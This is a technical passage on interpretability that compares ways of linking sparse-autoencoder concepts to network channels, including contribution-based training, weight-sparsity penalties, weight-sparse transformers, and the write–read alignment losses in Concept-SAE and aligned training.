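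The difference between Gemma and Llama is harder to interpret. In the calculation, every latent in the dictionary competes for attention, whereas only a few hundred might be active on real text. Llama's dictionary has 32,768 latents and Gemma's has 16,384, so it is harder for ten keys to receive most of the attention in Llama. Liu and Deng also suggest that a larger dictionary may split one latent into two with shorter write directions, which would weaken each one's matches. However, their score normalises each write direction first, so a difference in length alone would not affect it.

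### Training the autoencoder on contributions

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues train an autoencoder on the channels' contributions to the network's output, to avoid latents for information that the network doesn't use (*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, 2026). Their method, CODEC, explains a single number, usually the score of the network's top-rated class. In the image classifier ResNet-50, they used integrated gradients to calculate how much each position in each feature map contributed to that score, then summed over positions to get one number per channel. They repeated this for 50,000 images.

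The autoencoder learns to rebuild the positive contributions from a few active latents, which the paper calls modes. There are three times as many modes as channels, and their write weights can't be negative. Because these weights are in units of contribution, a channel's share of a mode's write weights is also its share of the effect the mode describes. A channel can't get a large share just because its activations are large.

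Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer the researchers examined, so most of the effect on an answer came from relatively few channels. In early layers, the channels that contributed most in favour of the answer at some positions also tended to contribute most against it at others, so a channel whose contributions sum to nearly zero across positions may still have large effects that cancel. This pattern weakened in deeper layers.

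To test the modes, Melander and colleagues found those most correlated with each class and removed the channels with the largest weights in them. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, modes trained on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes trained on activations.

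Part of this advantage comes from the contributions themselves. They use the gradient of the top class's score, which activations don't include, so they already carry information about which class the network chose. A tougher comparison would rank channels by their average contribution to each class, without an autoencoder, to show how much the modes add.

The method also worked on a vision transformer, though less well. In the residual stream, removing the channels that activation modes picked out in the later layers harmed other classes more than the intended one. Channels with large values for a class can therefore count against that class, an effect that contribution modes detect but activation modes miss. Redundancy limited the tests on MLP and attention layers. Removing an entire MLP or attention layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream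 carried enough information past the missing layer.

Using only positive contributions discards channels that improve a reading by subtracting a disturbance, like channel 2 in the (1, −1) example. Contributions also depend on the chosen output. If a network represents neckties but doesn't use them to choose its top class, CODEC has no contributions from which to learn a necktie mode. An ordinary SAE could still learn a necktie latent and show which channels it writes to.

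## Limiting each concept to a few channels

Scoring the channels ranks them but leaves all of them on the list. A standard SAE latent usually has nonzero read and write weights for every channel, so in a layer with 768 channels, an attribution for "beard" has 768 read entries and 768 write entries. One way to shorten the list is to force most of the weights to zero during training.

### Weight sparsity and activation sparsity

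Activation sparsity means few latents are active for any one input, so most entries of the code $z$ are zero. Weight sparsity instead connects each latent to only a few channels, whatever the input, so most entries of the matrices $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are zero.

A code can be sparse without each latent writing to only a few channels, and vice versa. Suppose that a layer has four channels and that a photograph activates only one latent, with write weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The code is as sparse as possible, but the latent writes to every channel. Now suppose that four latents each write to a different channel and represent properties that every photograph has to some degree, such as brightness and contrast. Each latent has only one nonzero write weight, but all four are active on every photograph.

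Both cases also occur in trained models. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) presents a small language model whose MLP layers keep the 8 largest of 8,192 neuron activations for each token and set the rest to zero. Its weights are unconstrained, so each neuron can read from and write to all 256 residual channels. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) creates the opposite case with synthetic data. The two concepts, called factors, are normally distributed and so almost never zero, but six of the seven observed variables depend on only one of them. On this data, a method that assumes sparse factors did worse than an ordinary autoencoder without that assumption.

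Weight sparsity also depends on the choice of axes, since a latent with one nonzero weight can have several after a rotation. A short channel list in a residual stream may therefore result as much from the choice of coordinates as from the concept.

### How a penalty produces zeros

The number of nonzero weights, like the number of active latents, has no useful gradient, so the usual substitute is again an L1 penalty, here on the weights. For example, a latent with write weights $d_j$ gets the penalty $\lambda \sum_j |d_j|$.

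To see why this produces zeros, take a single weight $d$ whose best value without a penalty is $a$, and minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(d - a)^2 + \lambda |d|$$

The penalty pulls the weight towards zero with the same force, $\lambda$, however small the weight becomes. The error term pulls it back towards $a$ with a force of at most $|a|$ on the way to zero. If $|a| \le \lambda$, the weight ends at exactly zero. Otherwise it stops $\lambda$ short of $a$:

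$$d = \mathrm{sign}(a)\,\max(|a| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.7 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. A squared penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} d^2$, would shrink 0.05 only to about 0.045, because it pulls less on smaller weights. Ordinary gradient steps tend to overshoot zero and jitter around it, so programmers either apply the formula after each step or set tiny weights to zero at the end.

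A group penalty treats several weights as a unit and penalises the length of the vector they form, $\lambda \|d_g\|_2$. If the best values without a penalty are $a_g$, the solution is

$$d_g = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\|a_g\|_2},\ 0\right) a_g$$

The group penalty sets the whole group to zero if the group's length is at most $\lambda$. Otherwise, it shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so none becomes zero. For the pair (0.3, 0.4) and $\lambda = 0.35$, the L1 penalty gives (0, 0.05) and the group penalty gives (0.09, 0.12). At $\lambda = 0.5$, the group penalty sets both weights to zero.

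The way weights are grouped determines which connections a penalty removes. In a convolutional layer, a 3 by 3 filter may link a latent to a channel through nine weights. An L1 penalty can zero eight of them and leave the link in place, while a penalty on all nine as a group can remove the link by zeroing them together. Grouping a latent's read weight with its write weight for the same channel makes the latent read from and write to the same channels. Grouping all the weights that connect a channel to any latent removes that channel from every concept, but each concept can still use all the remaining channels. Concept-SAE's training loss also includes penalties on weights.

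Limiting a concept to reading from a few channels can make its reading less accurate, a problem that limiting the channels it writes to may not cause. In the earlier two-channel example, where channel 1 carries $s + n$ and channel 2 carries $n$, the concept writes only to channel 1, but its correct read weights are (1, −1). An L1 penalty on the read weights favours (1, 0) because this halves the penalty, but the reading then includes the disturbance $n$.

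### Rescaling instead of removing

Training can lower an L1 penalty on weights without removing any connections, through the same kind of rescaling that weakens the L1 penalty on latent values. Suppose the penalty covers only the read weights, which are (0.6, 0.8). Dividing them and the bias by 100 and multiplying the write weights by 100 reduces the penalty from 1.4 to 0.014, but the latent still reads from both channels. The same rescaling works for any two layers with a ReLU between them.

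Penalising both layers prevents rescaling from shrinking the penalty to zero. Let $R$ be the sum of a latent's absolute read weights and $D$ the sum of its absolute write weights. Multiplying the read weights by $c$ and dividing the write weights by $c$ makes the penalty proportional to $cR + D/c$. This expression has a minimum of $2\sqrt{RD}$ at $c = \sqrt{D/R}$, so reducing the penalty further requires reducing the product $RD$.

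The earlier remedy, holding each write direction at length 1, is simpler and also makes the L1 norm a measure of how spread out each latent's writes are. A latent that writes to one channel then has an L1 norm of 1, while one that writes equally to $n$ channels has a norm of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 2.8 for 8 channels and 27.7 for 768. A limit on the number of nonzero weights needs no such correction, because multiplying the weights by a nonzero constant doesn't change how many are nonzero.

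### Simple structure and sparse components

Statisticians wanted to link each hidden factor to a short list of variables long before anyone tried to explain neural networks. Factor analysis describes many measured variables, such as scores on school tests, by a few hidden factors. Its loadings correspond to write weights. The data alone can't determine the loadings, because rotating the factors gives different loadings that fit equally well.

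The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed choosing a rotation with simple structure, in which each variable depends on few factors. Henry Kaiser's 1958 varimax method finds such a rotation by maximising the variance of the squared loadings within each factor. If two variables have loadings (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each factor's squared loadings are both 0.5, so their variance is zero. Rotating by 45 degrees gives loadings of (1, 0) and (0, 1), up to sign, and raises the variance to 0.25.

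Varimax doesn't worsen the fit, but it seldom produces loadings that are exactly zero. Sparse principal component analysis, which statisticians developed in the 2000s, produces exact zeros by adding an L1 limit to the weights, but its components explain less of the variation in the data. Both methods are designed to find the simplest loadings, which aren't necessarily the true ones.

### When a sparse decoder identifies the concepts

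Moran and colleagues prove that sparse loadings can single out the true factors, even when the variables depend on them in nonlinear ways. Their model gives each observed variable $j$ a selector $w_j$, with one entry per factor:

$$x_j = f_j(w_j \odot z) + \text{noise}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the selector and the factors are multiplied entry by entry, and a neural network computes $f$. If an entry of $w_j$ is zero, variable $j$ can't depend on the corresponding factor.

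The main assumption is that every factor has at least two anchors, which are variables that depend on that factor alone and do so through the same function. In text, an anchor might be a word that occurs only in articles about one topic. Nobody has to know in advance which variables are the anchors.

Under this and some further assumptions, any two solutions that fit infinite data equally well contain the same factors. The factors may be in a different order, and each factor's scale may be stretched or bent in a reversible way, but no factor in one solution can be a mixture of factors from the other. For example, if one solution has separate factors for sports and politics, another can't replace them with two blends of sports and politics.

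A linear example shows how covariances can identify anchors. Suppose two factors each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. Variables 1 and 2 are anchors equal to the first factor, variables 3 and 4 are anchors equal to the second, and variable 5 is the average of the two factors. Variable 1 has a covariance of 1 with variable 2, 0.8 with variable 5 and 0.6 with variables 3 and 4, so its largest covariance is with the other anchor of the same factor. This would fail if variable 5 were the sum of the factors, because its covariance with variable 1 would be 1.6. The theorem therefore excludes mixed variables that are too strongly coupled to a factor. It also requires each factor's variance to be larger than its covariance with any other factor. A dataset violates this condition if sports and politics always occur together in its articles, or if beards and ties always occur together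 in its photographs.

In the synthetic experiment, the method started with five factors, set three of them to zero and recovered the two real ones. Recovery worked until the correlation between the factors exceeded about 0.4. The anchors in this data included $z_1$ and $2z_1$, which are proportional but not equal, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) gives a new proof that requires the anchors to match only up to a constant multiple.

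Network activations, unlike pixels, satisfy the model's requirement that each variable mean the same thing in every sample, because a channel always has the same weights attached to it. The anchor assumption is much harder to satisfy. It requires two anchor channels per concept, so 768 channels can support at most 384 concepts, and an SAE with 16,384 latents would need 32,768 anchor channels. A residual stream with arbitrary axes may have no anchors at all. The model also assumes normally distributed factors, whereas most concepts are absent from most inputs. The theorem describes the best possible solution but doesn't guarantee that training finds it.

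When there are more concepts than channels, recovery has to rely on activation sparsity. Shi and colleagues report that a search for sparse codes needs a number of channels roughly proportional to the number of concepts active at once, apart from a logarithmic factor. A single linear reading needs nearly the square of the number of active concepts.

### 171 concepts per channel

Suppose that a layer has 768 channels, that an SAE finds 16,384 concepts in it, and that weight sparsity limits each concept to 8 channels. The average number of concepts per channel is

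$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 8}{768} \approx 171$$

Even when each concept uses only a few channels, many concepts still share each channel. If every concept wrote to just one channel, there would still be about 21 concepts per channel. Finding that "beard" uses channel 300 therefore doesn't show that channel 300 means "beard".

A real network can have sharing on this scale. Korznikov and colleagues found that the neurons in their sparse model's MLP were mostly interpretable. They then trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate it, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones.

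A concept's 8 channels can still identify it, because there are about $3 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose 8 channels from 768. Suppose 30 concepts are active, each with 8 randomly chosen channels. The chance that another active concept writes to a given channel of "beard" is about 26%, so on average about 6 of its 8 channels carry only "beard". If every concept wrote to every channel, all 30 would be mixed together in all 768. This result requires both weight sparsity and activation sparsity.

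Weight sparsity concentrates interference in fewer pairs of concepts but doesn't reduce the average. If two concepts each write to 8 of 768 channels, with equally large weights of random sign, they have no channel in common 92% of the time, and their directions are then exactly perpendicular. If they share one channel, their cosine similarity is 0.125 or −0.125, compared with a typical size of about 0.04 for directions spread over all 768 channels. The average squared similarity is 1/768 whether the directions use 8 channels or all 768.

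### Evidence from ordinary networks

Sparse probing was an early way to test whether concepts in ordinary language models use few channels. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They trained linear classifiers to detect a concept from at most $k$ neurons and varied $k$ to see how many were necessary. Early layers appeared to represent many concepts through combinations of polysemantic neurons, while some neurons in the middle layers appeared to be dedicated to a single concept.

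Such a classifier shows how many neurons are enough to read a concept. If some neurons are redundant, the network may write the concept to many more. Like other probes, the classifier can't show whether the network itself uses the neurons the classifier reads.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later studied how many channels a network needs to produce a certain behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked channels by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones and replaced the others with their averages. The channels they kept form a circuit, the part of the network responsible for a behaviour.

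Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. The output is a linear function of the neurons, so the two circuits describe the same computation in different coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons give smaller circuits because they are a privileged basis, unlike the output coordinates. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, roughly the same number as with SAE latents. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output coordinates.

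The verb-agreement experiment doesn't measure what else the circuit's 200 neurons do, so it doesn't show that they are used only for "plural". The evidence on individual concepts is less systematic. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons with large effects. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the two neurons in the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. A few neurons can therefore control a concept, but because the researchers selected neurons by hand, it's hard to say how many represent it.

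### Networks trained with few connections

An alternative is to train a network so that its concepts have to use few channels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They left each neuron at least four nonzero weights to keep it from becoming permanently inactive. Using a smooth approximation to the number of nonzero weights, instead of this cut-off, gave consistently worse results.

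The models also had mild activation sparsity, with a quarter of the values nonzero at each place where a layer reads, computes or writes. Weight sparsity seemed to encourage further activation sparsity. As the weights became sparser, activations in the residual stream became more concentrated in a few large values, although no rule required this.

To measure how compact the computations were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. Circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

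The string-closing circuit has 9 connections. The first MLP writes to one residual channel that detects an opening quotation mark and to another that is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. A later attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. In a circuit for nested lists, an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and the size of another channel's value represents the depth of nesting. The model computes this depth as an average over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute it and lead to a wrong closing bracket. This happened in the full model and in dense models of similar ability.

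These networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of the same ability. Current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but gain little speed from scattered zeros. In the sparse models, several channels still often share a concept and also serve other purposes, especially in harder tasks. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. More channels mean fewer concepts per channel, and the researchers suggest that widths closer to those of large SAEs might remove the remaining overlap.

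To apply the method to existing networks, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, connecting their activations with linear maps called bridges. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and transferred the change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, and they describe these results as preliminary.

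The small circuits may also make the model's computation look cleaner than it is. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but argues that the pruned circuits don't match what the sparse models compute. Pruning searches for any small circuit that can solve the task, even if the full model doesn't rely on that circuit. Gao and colleagues confirmed that removing the circuit badly damages performance, but they concede that their circuits don't pass stricter tests of faithfulness.

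Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights across ordinary text, so they didn't have to choose tasks. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect, with at most 25% occurring where the rule didn't apply. It also had to hold reliably on ten new sets of text.

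By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model were interpretable, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. These two models differ in much more than sparsity. When a sparse and a dense model shared the same architecture and were trained on the same stories, 9.6% of the sparse model's weights were interpretable, compared with 1.5% of the dense model's. Part of the gap may exist because single weights in dense models usually have tiny effects that are hard to measure, but the sparse models also had a higher share of interpretable weights among those with effects of similar size.

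The remaining 85% or more of the nonzero weights in the sparse models may still have a clear purpose. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so they couldn't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Rules that worked often described something narrower than what the neuron responds to. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero read weights, some of which matter mainly for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones.

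## Training losses that make a concept write where it reads

Even if a latent reads from only eight channels and writes to only eight, these could be sixteen different channels. *Concept-SAE*, a method for image classifiers, adds a loss that pushes the write weights towards the read weights, so that one short list of channels can describe the concept. The loss can improve an attribution only if it is strong enough to have an effect and the concept's read and write channels are the same in the first place.

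### Labels for presence and position

*Concept-SAE* gets its concepts by prompting the language model GPT-4o for visual attributes that apply to several categories of image and have a clear outline. For a dataset of faces, this gave 37 labels in 11 groups, including "goatee", "dimples" and "receding hairline". A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, classifies each concept as present or absent in each image. A segmentation model called ClipSeg produces a mask that marks the concept's region. If the vision-language model classifies a concept as absent, the method sets the whole mask to zero.

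Masks can help separate concepts that always occur together, but a latent can still learn to predict one concept's region from evidence in another. If beards and ties always appear together, they have the same presence labels, but the beard's mask covers the chin and the tie's covers the chest. If the faces are also always centred, the chin is in the same place in every photograph, so a channel that responds to ties can predict the beard's mask quite well. Masks are also of little use for concepts without a definite region, such as an overall texture, which the paper names as a limitation.

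### From the activation to a score and a mask

The encoder, called the concept tokenizer, has several steps. A matrix $W_{proj}$ turns the activation into embeddings. A second matrix, $W_{merge}$, adds these up with different weights for each concept, which gives a vector $v_i$ for concept $i$. Two linear layers then compute a score and a mask from this vector:

$$s_i = \sigma(v_i \cdot w_i^{score} + b_i^{score}), \qquad m_i = v_i W_i^{seg} + b_i^{seg}$$

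The score $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and corresponds to the latent's value in an ordinary SAE. The mask $m_i$ shows where in the image the concept is. If $S$ and $M$ are the labels for presence and position, the training loss is

$$\|S - s\|_2^2 + \|M - m\|_2^2 + 0.1\,\|W_{merge}\|_1$$

The last term is a penalty on weights, intended to make each concept read from few sources.

The entries of $W_{merge}$ are the closest thing to read weights, but whether each one belongs to a single channel depends on $W_{proj}$. If $W_{proj}$ works on each feature map separately, every merge weight belongs to one channel. If $W_{proj}$ instead mixes two channels into $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, merge weights of (1, 0) read from both channels, while merge weights of (1, 1) give $2x_1$ and read only from the first. In that case, a sparse $W_{merge}$ would reveal little about how many channels the concept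 uses.

*Concept-SAE* describes merging evidence from "channels or patches". In a vision transformer, a merge over patches has one weight per patch, so the weights select image locations. $W_{proj}$, which has no sparsity penalty, would then select the channels. The rest of the method is relevant to channel attribution only where $W_{merge}$ has one weight per channel, which is most plausible in a convolutional network.

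### The aggregator and the free latents

The second stage freezes the tokenizer and trains a decoder, the concept aggregator. It multiplies each mask by its score, so a concept with a score near zero contributes almost nothing. An MLP turns the results into concept features, and a final layer with weights $W_{aggr}$ turns those into a rebuilt activation $\hat h_{concept}$. Because the aggregator receives only scores and masks, two beards with the same score and outline lead to the same contribution, whatever their colour. Its loss is

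$$\|\hat h_{concept} - h\|_2^2 + 0.01\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W_{merge}) \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(W_{aggr}^\top)\big) + \|W_{aggr}\|_1$$

The middle term links writing to reading. The transpose gives $W_{aggr}$ the same layout as $W_{merge}$, with one row per concept.

The third stage adds 36 free latents, which have the same architecture but no labels. They learn to rebuild whatever the concepts leave out:

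$$\|\hat h_{free} + \hat h_{concept} - h\|_2^2 + \|T_{free}(h)\|_1$$

$T_{free}(h)$ is the output of the free tokenizer, so this penalty produces activation sparsity. The concept scores have no such penalty and are sparse only because most labels are zero for most images. The three stages run for 30, 50 and 30 passes through the data.

According to *Concept-SAE*, training in stages keeps the labelled concepts from leaking into the free latents. But none of the losses has a term that makes the concept part and the free part orthogonal, or even uncorrelated. Training in stages helps somewhat, because a least-squares fit leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with whatever it fitted. The L1 penalty on $W_{aggr}$ weakens this effect. If it shrinks a write weight from 0.8 to 0.6, a quarter of the concept's contribution to that channel stays in the remainder, and a free latent can reduce the error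 by representing it. Finding all the channels for "beard" therefore requires checking the free latents too.

### What the KL term compares

The KL divergence measures how far one list of shares, $q$, is from another, $p$. Each list adds up to 1:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The KL divergence between two lists of shares, $p$ and $q$, is zero if the lists are identical, and it is measured in nats. The softmax turns weights into shares by raising $e$ to the power of each weight and dividing by the total. Here $p$ comes from a concept's merge weights, which no longer change, and $q$ comes from its write weights. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to write weight $j$ is $q_j - p_j$, so training raises the write weights of channels whose share is smaller in $q$ than in $p$ and lowers those of channels whose share is larger.

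The order of $p$ and $q$ in the KL divergence matters. If the read shares are (0.5, 0.5) and the write shares are (0.99, 0.01), the concept hardly writes to a channel it reads from, and the divergence is 1.61 nats. If the read and write shares are swapped, the concept writes to a channel it hardly reads from, and the divergence is 0.64 nats.

**Negative weights.** Suppose a concept has read weights (2, 0, −2). Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, so the shares are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The third channel affects the reading as strongly as the first, but its share is less than a seventh of that of the second channel, which the concept doesn't read. The loss is 0.35 nats if the write weights omit the positive link (0, 0, −2), but only 0.065 nats if they omit the negative link (2, 0, 0).

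The signs are also partly arbitrary. If a concept's merge weights and the weights that compute its score and mask from $v_i$ all change sign, the tokenizer's outputs stay the same, provided no nonlinear function comes right after the merge. The L1 penalty doesn't change either. But the read weights become (−2, 0, 2), and the third channel now has a share of 0.87. The random starting weights can therefore affect which of the two channels the KL term favours.

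Adding a constant to every weight doesn't change their softmax. The KL divergence between the softmaxes of write weights (4, 2, 0) and read weights (2, 0, −2) is therefore zero, even though the concept writes to the second channel without reading it and reads the third without writing to it. The L1 penalty discourages this shift, since it is 6 for these write weights but would be 4 if they matched the read weights. In a wide layer where most weights are zero, a shift would increase the penalty much more.

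**Small weights.** The softmax also almost erases small differences when there are many channels. The table shows a 512-channel layer in which a concept reads from only one channel. The last column gives the KL divergence when all the write weights are zero, so the aggregator ignores the concept's channel.

| Read weight | Channel's share | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22% | 0.00001 |
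| 1 | 0.53% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0.016 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| 6 | 44% | 2.1 |

With all weights at zero, every channel has a share of 0.195%, and a weight of 0.1 barely raises it. A channel needs a weight of about 6.2 to get half the total if the others stay at zero. One common initialization rule starts the weights of a layer with 512 inputs within about 0.04 of zero, and the L1 penalty then pushes them closer to zero. The tokenizer's merge weights can also shrink while later weights grow to compensate, which makes the shares more equal without changing the tokenizer's outputs.

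Suppose a concept reads only from channel 1 and writes only to channel 2, each with a weight of 0.1. The read and write channels don't overlap, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00002 nats. Its slope with respect to either write weight is about 0.0002 in magnitude, which the coefficient of 0.01 reduces to 0.000002. The L1 penalty on a nonzero write weight has a slope of 1. Adam rescales each weight's total gradient but doesn't change the proportions between the terms.

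With these coefficients, the KL term can't outweigh the L1 penalty at any weight. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so $|q_j - p_j|$ is at most 1 and the KL term's slope is at most 0.01 in size. The KL term alone can't move a write weight away from zero, so the concept will write to a channel whose weight is zero only if doing so reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset the L1 penalty. Exchanging the two coefficients would remove this limit, but for weights around 0.1 the KL term's slope would still be only 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for the L1 penalty.

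These figures are for an L1 norm that is a plain sum, as in the stated loss. If the code averages over the weights instead, the L1 penalty's slope would be about 0.00005 with 37 concepts and 512 channels. That is still well above 0.000002, but the KL term could outweigh the penalty for a concept with large read weights.

**The axis of the softmax.** So far, each softmax has been over the channels of one concept. The loss as written would also allow a softmax over the concepts that use one channel, which would compare the concepts' shares of that channel instead. Suppose two concepts both have read weights (3, 1) on two channels and both write equally to the two channels. With a softmax over channels, each concept has read shares of 0.88 and 0.12 and write shares of 0.5 and 0.5, so the KL divergence is 0.33 nats. With a softmax over concepts, every share is 0.5 and the KL divergence is zero,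 even though the writes don't match the reads.

The experiments in *Concept-SAE* don't compare training with and without the KL term, so nobody has measured how much it changes the write weights. The calculations suggest it changes them very little unless the read weights are unusually large.

### Should a concept write where it reads?

A stronger loss could easily fix this. For example, it could compare shares of absolute weight, which treat 2 and −2 alike and don't depend on scale. Whether it should is a separate matter. The argument for alignment needs four premises:

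1. The network stores each concept in particular channels.
2. A good detector for a concept reads from those channels and no others.
3. The decoder should write the concept to the channels that store it.
4. The reconstruction loss alone doesn't make the decoder do this.

The first three premises imply that the read and write channels should be the same, and the fourth gives a reason to add a loss. The first is more plausible in a convolutional layer than in a residual stream, where the coordinates are largely arbitrary. The third is hard to dispute if the purpose of the write weights is to show where a concept is.

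The second premise is false in general. In the two-channel example with a shared disturbance, the correct read weights for the concept $s$ are (1, −1), but its correct write weights are (1, 0). For the disturbance $n$, the correct read weights are (0, 1) and the correct write weights are (1, 1). The KL term penalises the correct write weights in both cases, by 0.07 nats for $s$ and 0.11 nats for $n$.

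With the coefficient of 0.01, this does almost no harm. If $s$ and $n$ are independent, $s$ has variance 1, and there is no L1 penalty, the best write weights for $s$ move from (1, 0) by less than 0.001. With a coefficient of 1, they move to about (1.06, −0.06), and the concept appears to write a little to a channel that doesn't contain it. A term strong enough to make the two lists of channels match would move the weights much further.

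Redundant channels are a problem for the second premise too. Suppose two channels always have the same value, but later layers use only the first. A sparse detector needs just one of them and might choose the second. If it does, the reconstruction loss favours writing to both channels, while alignment favours writing only to the second. The more alignment succeeds, the less switching the concept off changes the network's answer. A detector can therefore read a concept perfectly from a channel where intervening has little effect. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) cites earlier work on language models in which latents that responded strongly to a concept failed to control it when researchers changed them. Redundancy is only one possible cause.

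The fourth premise is doubtful for a method that freezes its tokenizer. With the scores and masks fixed, and if the MLP's output is also held fixed, fitting the aggregator's last layer is an ordinary regression of the channels on the concept features. Without penalties, the solution is the write weights that best reconstruct the channels, which Haufe and colleagues call the pattern. An alignment term can only move the weights away from this solution.

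Aligning the write weights with the read weights could improve on the reconstruction loss alone in two situations. The first is when two concepts have features that always occur in the same proportion. Many different write weights then rebuild the channels equally well, and alignment could help choose among them. But often the labels can't separate the two concepts either, so the read weights are no better a guide. The second is when a concept is rare. If only a few photographs contain scars, the regression may pick up chance correlations with unrelated channels, and a preference for the read channels could reduce this error. Alignment would be reasonable here as a weak assumption that plenty of data can override. Agreement between read and write weights still isn't evidence that an attribution is correct, because the alignment loss produces agreement whether or not the channels are right.

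### Tied weights, a shared start and aligned training

SAEs for language models link reading and writing in other ways, mostly to make training work better. Weight tying keeps each latent's read weights equal to its write weights. Transpose initialisation makes them equal only at the start of training. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, fix one number per latent, the dot product of its read and write weights. The two-channel example shows how much these constraints differ:

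| Method | Constraint | Allows read weights (1, −1) with write weights (1, 0)? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight tying | Equal throughout training | No |
| Transpose initialisation | Equal at the start | Yes |
| Aligned training | Dot product of 1 | Yes |
| KL term | Similar softmax shares | Yes, for 0.07 nats |

If $s = 2$ and $n = 5$, the activation is (7, 5). A tied SAE with the correct read weights, (1, −1) and (0, 1), computes the correct values, 2 and 5, but it has to write with the same weights, so it rebuilds the activation as (2, 3). A tied SAE can rebuild (7, 5) exactly if one latent reads and writes channel 1 and the other reads and writes channel 2. The first latent then has the value 7, which is the sum of the two concepts. This solution has a lower reconstruction loss, so tying makes the read and write channels agree, but the first latent no longer represents $s$.

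Transpose initialisation avoids this drawback because the read and write weights can separate as soon as training begins. If each write direction has length 1, the dot product between each latent's read and write weights starts at 1, but no constraint keeps it there. Any similarity between them at the end of training must therefore be compatible with the reconstruction loss, although some of it may be left over from initialisation.

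Aligned training keeps the dot product at 1. Brzozowski and Chung justify this with a tiny SAE that has one latent, no biases and a single activation $x$ to rebuild. If $w$ contains the read weights and $d$ the write weights, perfect reconstruction requires

$$x = (w \cdot x)\, d$$

So $x$ must be a multiple of $d$, say $x = \alpha d$. Substituting this gives $\alpha = \alpha\,(w \cdot d)$, so $w \cdot d = 1$. This means that a latent that writes its concept into an otherwise empty activation and then reads the result should get back the value it wrote. If the dot product were 0.5, it would get back half that value.

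To enforce the constraint, the method trains a free vector $a$ for each latent and computes the read weights from it:

$$w = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\|d\|_2^2}\, d$$

This adds just enough of the write direction to bring the dot product to 1. For instance, $a = (0.5, -1)$ and $d = (1, 0)$ give $w = (1, -1)$. The constraint fixes the component of $w$ along $d$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ free, so in a layer with 768 channels it removes one of each latent's 768 degrees of freedom. If the write weights are (1, 0), read weights of (1, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 20) all satisfy it, so a latent can be "aligned" in this sense without reading and writing the same channels.

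This makes aligned training compatible with the inverse-matrix account of reading, in which $A^{-1}A$ is the identity matrix. The diagonal entries are the dot products that aligned training fixes at 1. The off-diagonal zeros correspond to the overlaps between different concepts that Doumanoglou and colleagues penalise. Aligned training doesn't constrain those overlaps or rule out feature absorption. In the earlier example of the animal latent that ignores elephants, both latents have a dot product of 1.

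The derivation leaves out biases. In a ReLU encoder, a bias that suppresses interference also lowers the latent's value. An ordinary SAE can compensate by reading more strongly, but a dot product fixed at 1 prevents this. TopK encoders can suppress weak readings without a bias, so they need not have this problem.

### What aligned training improves

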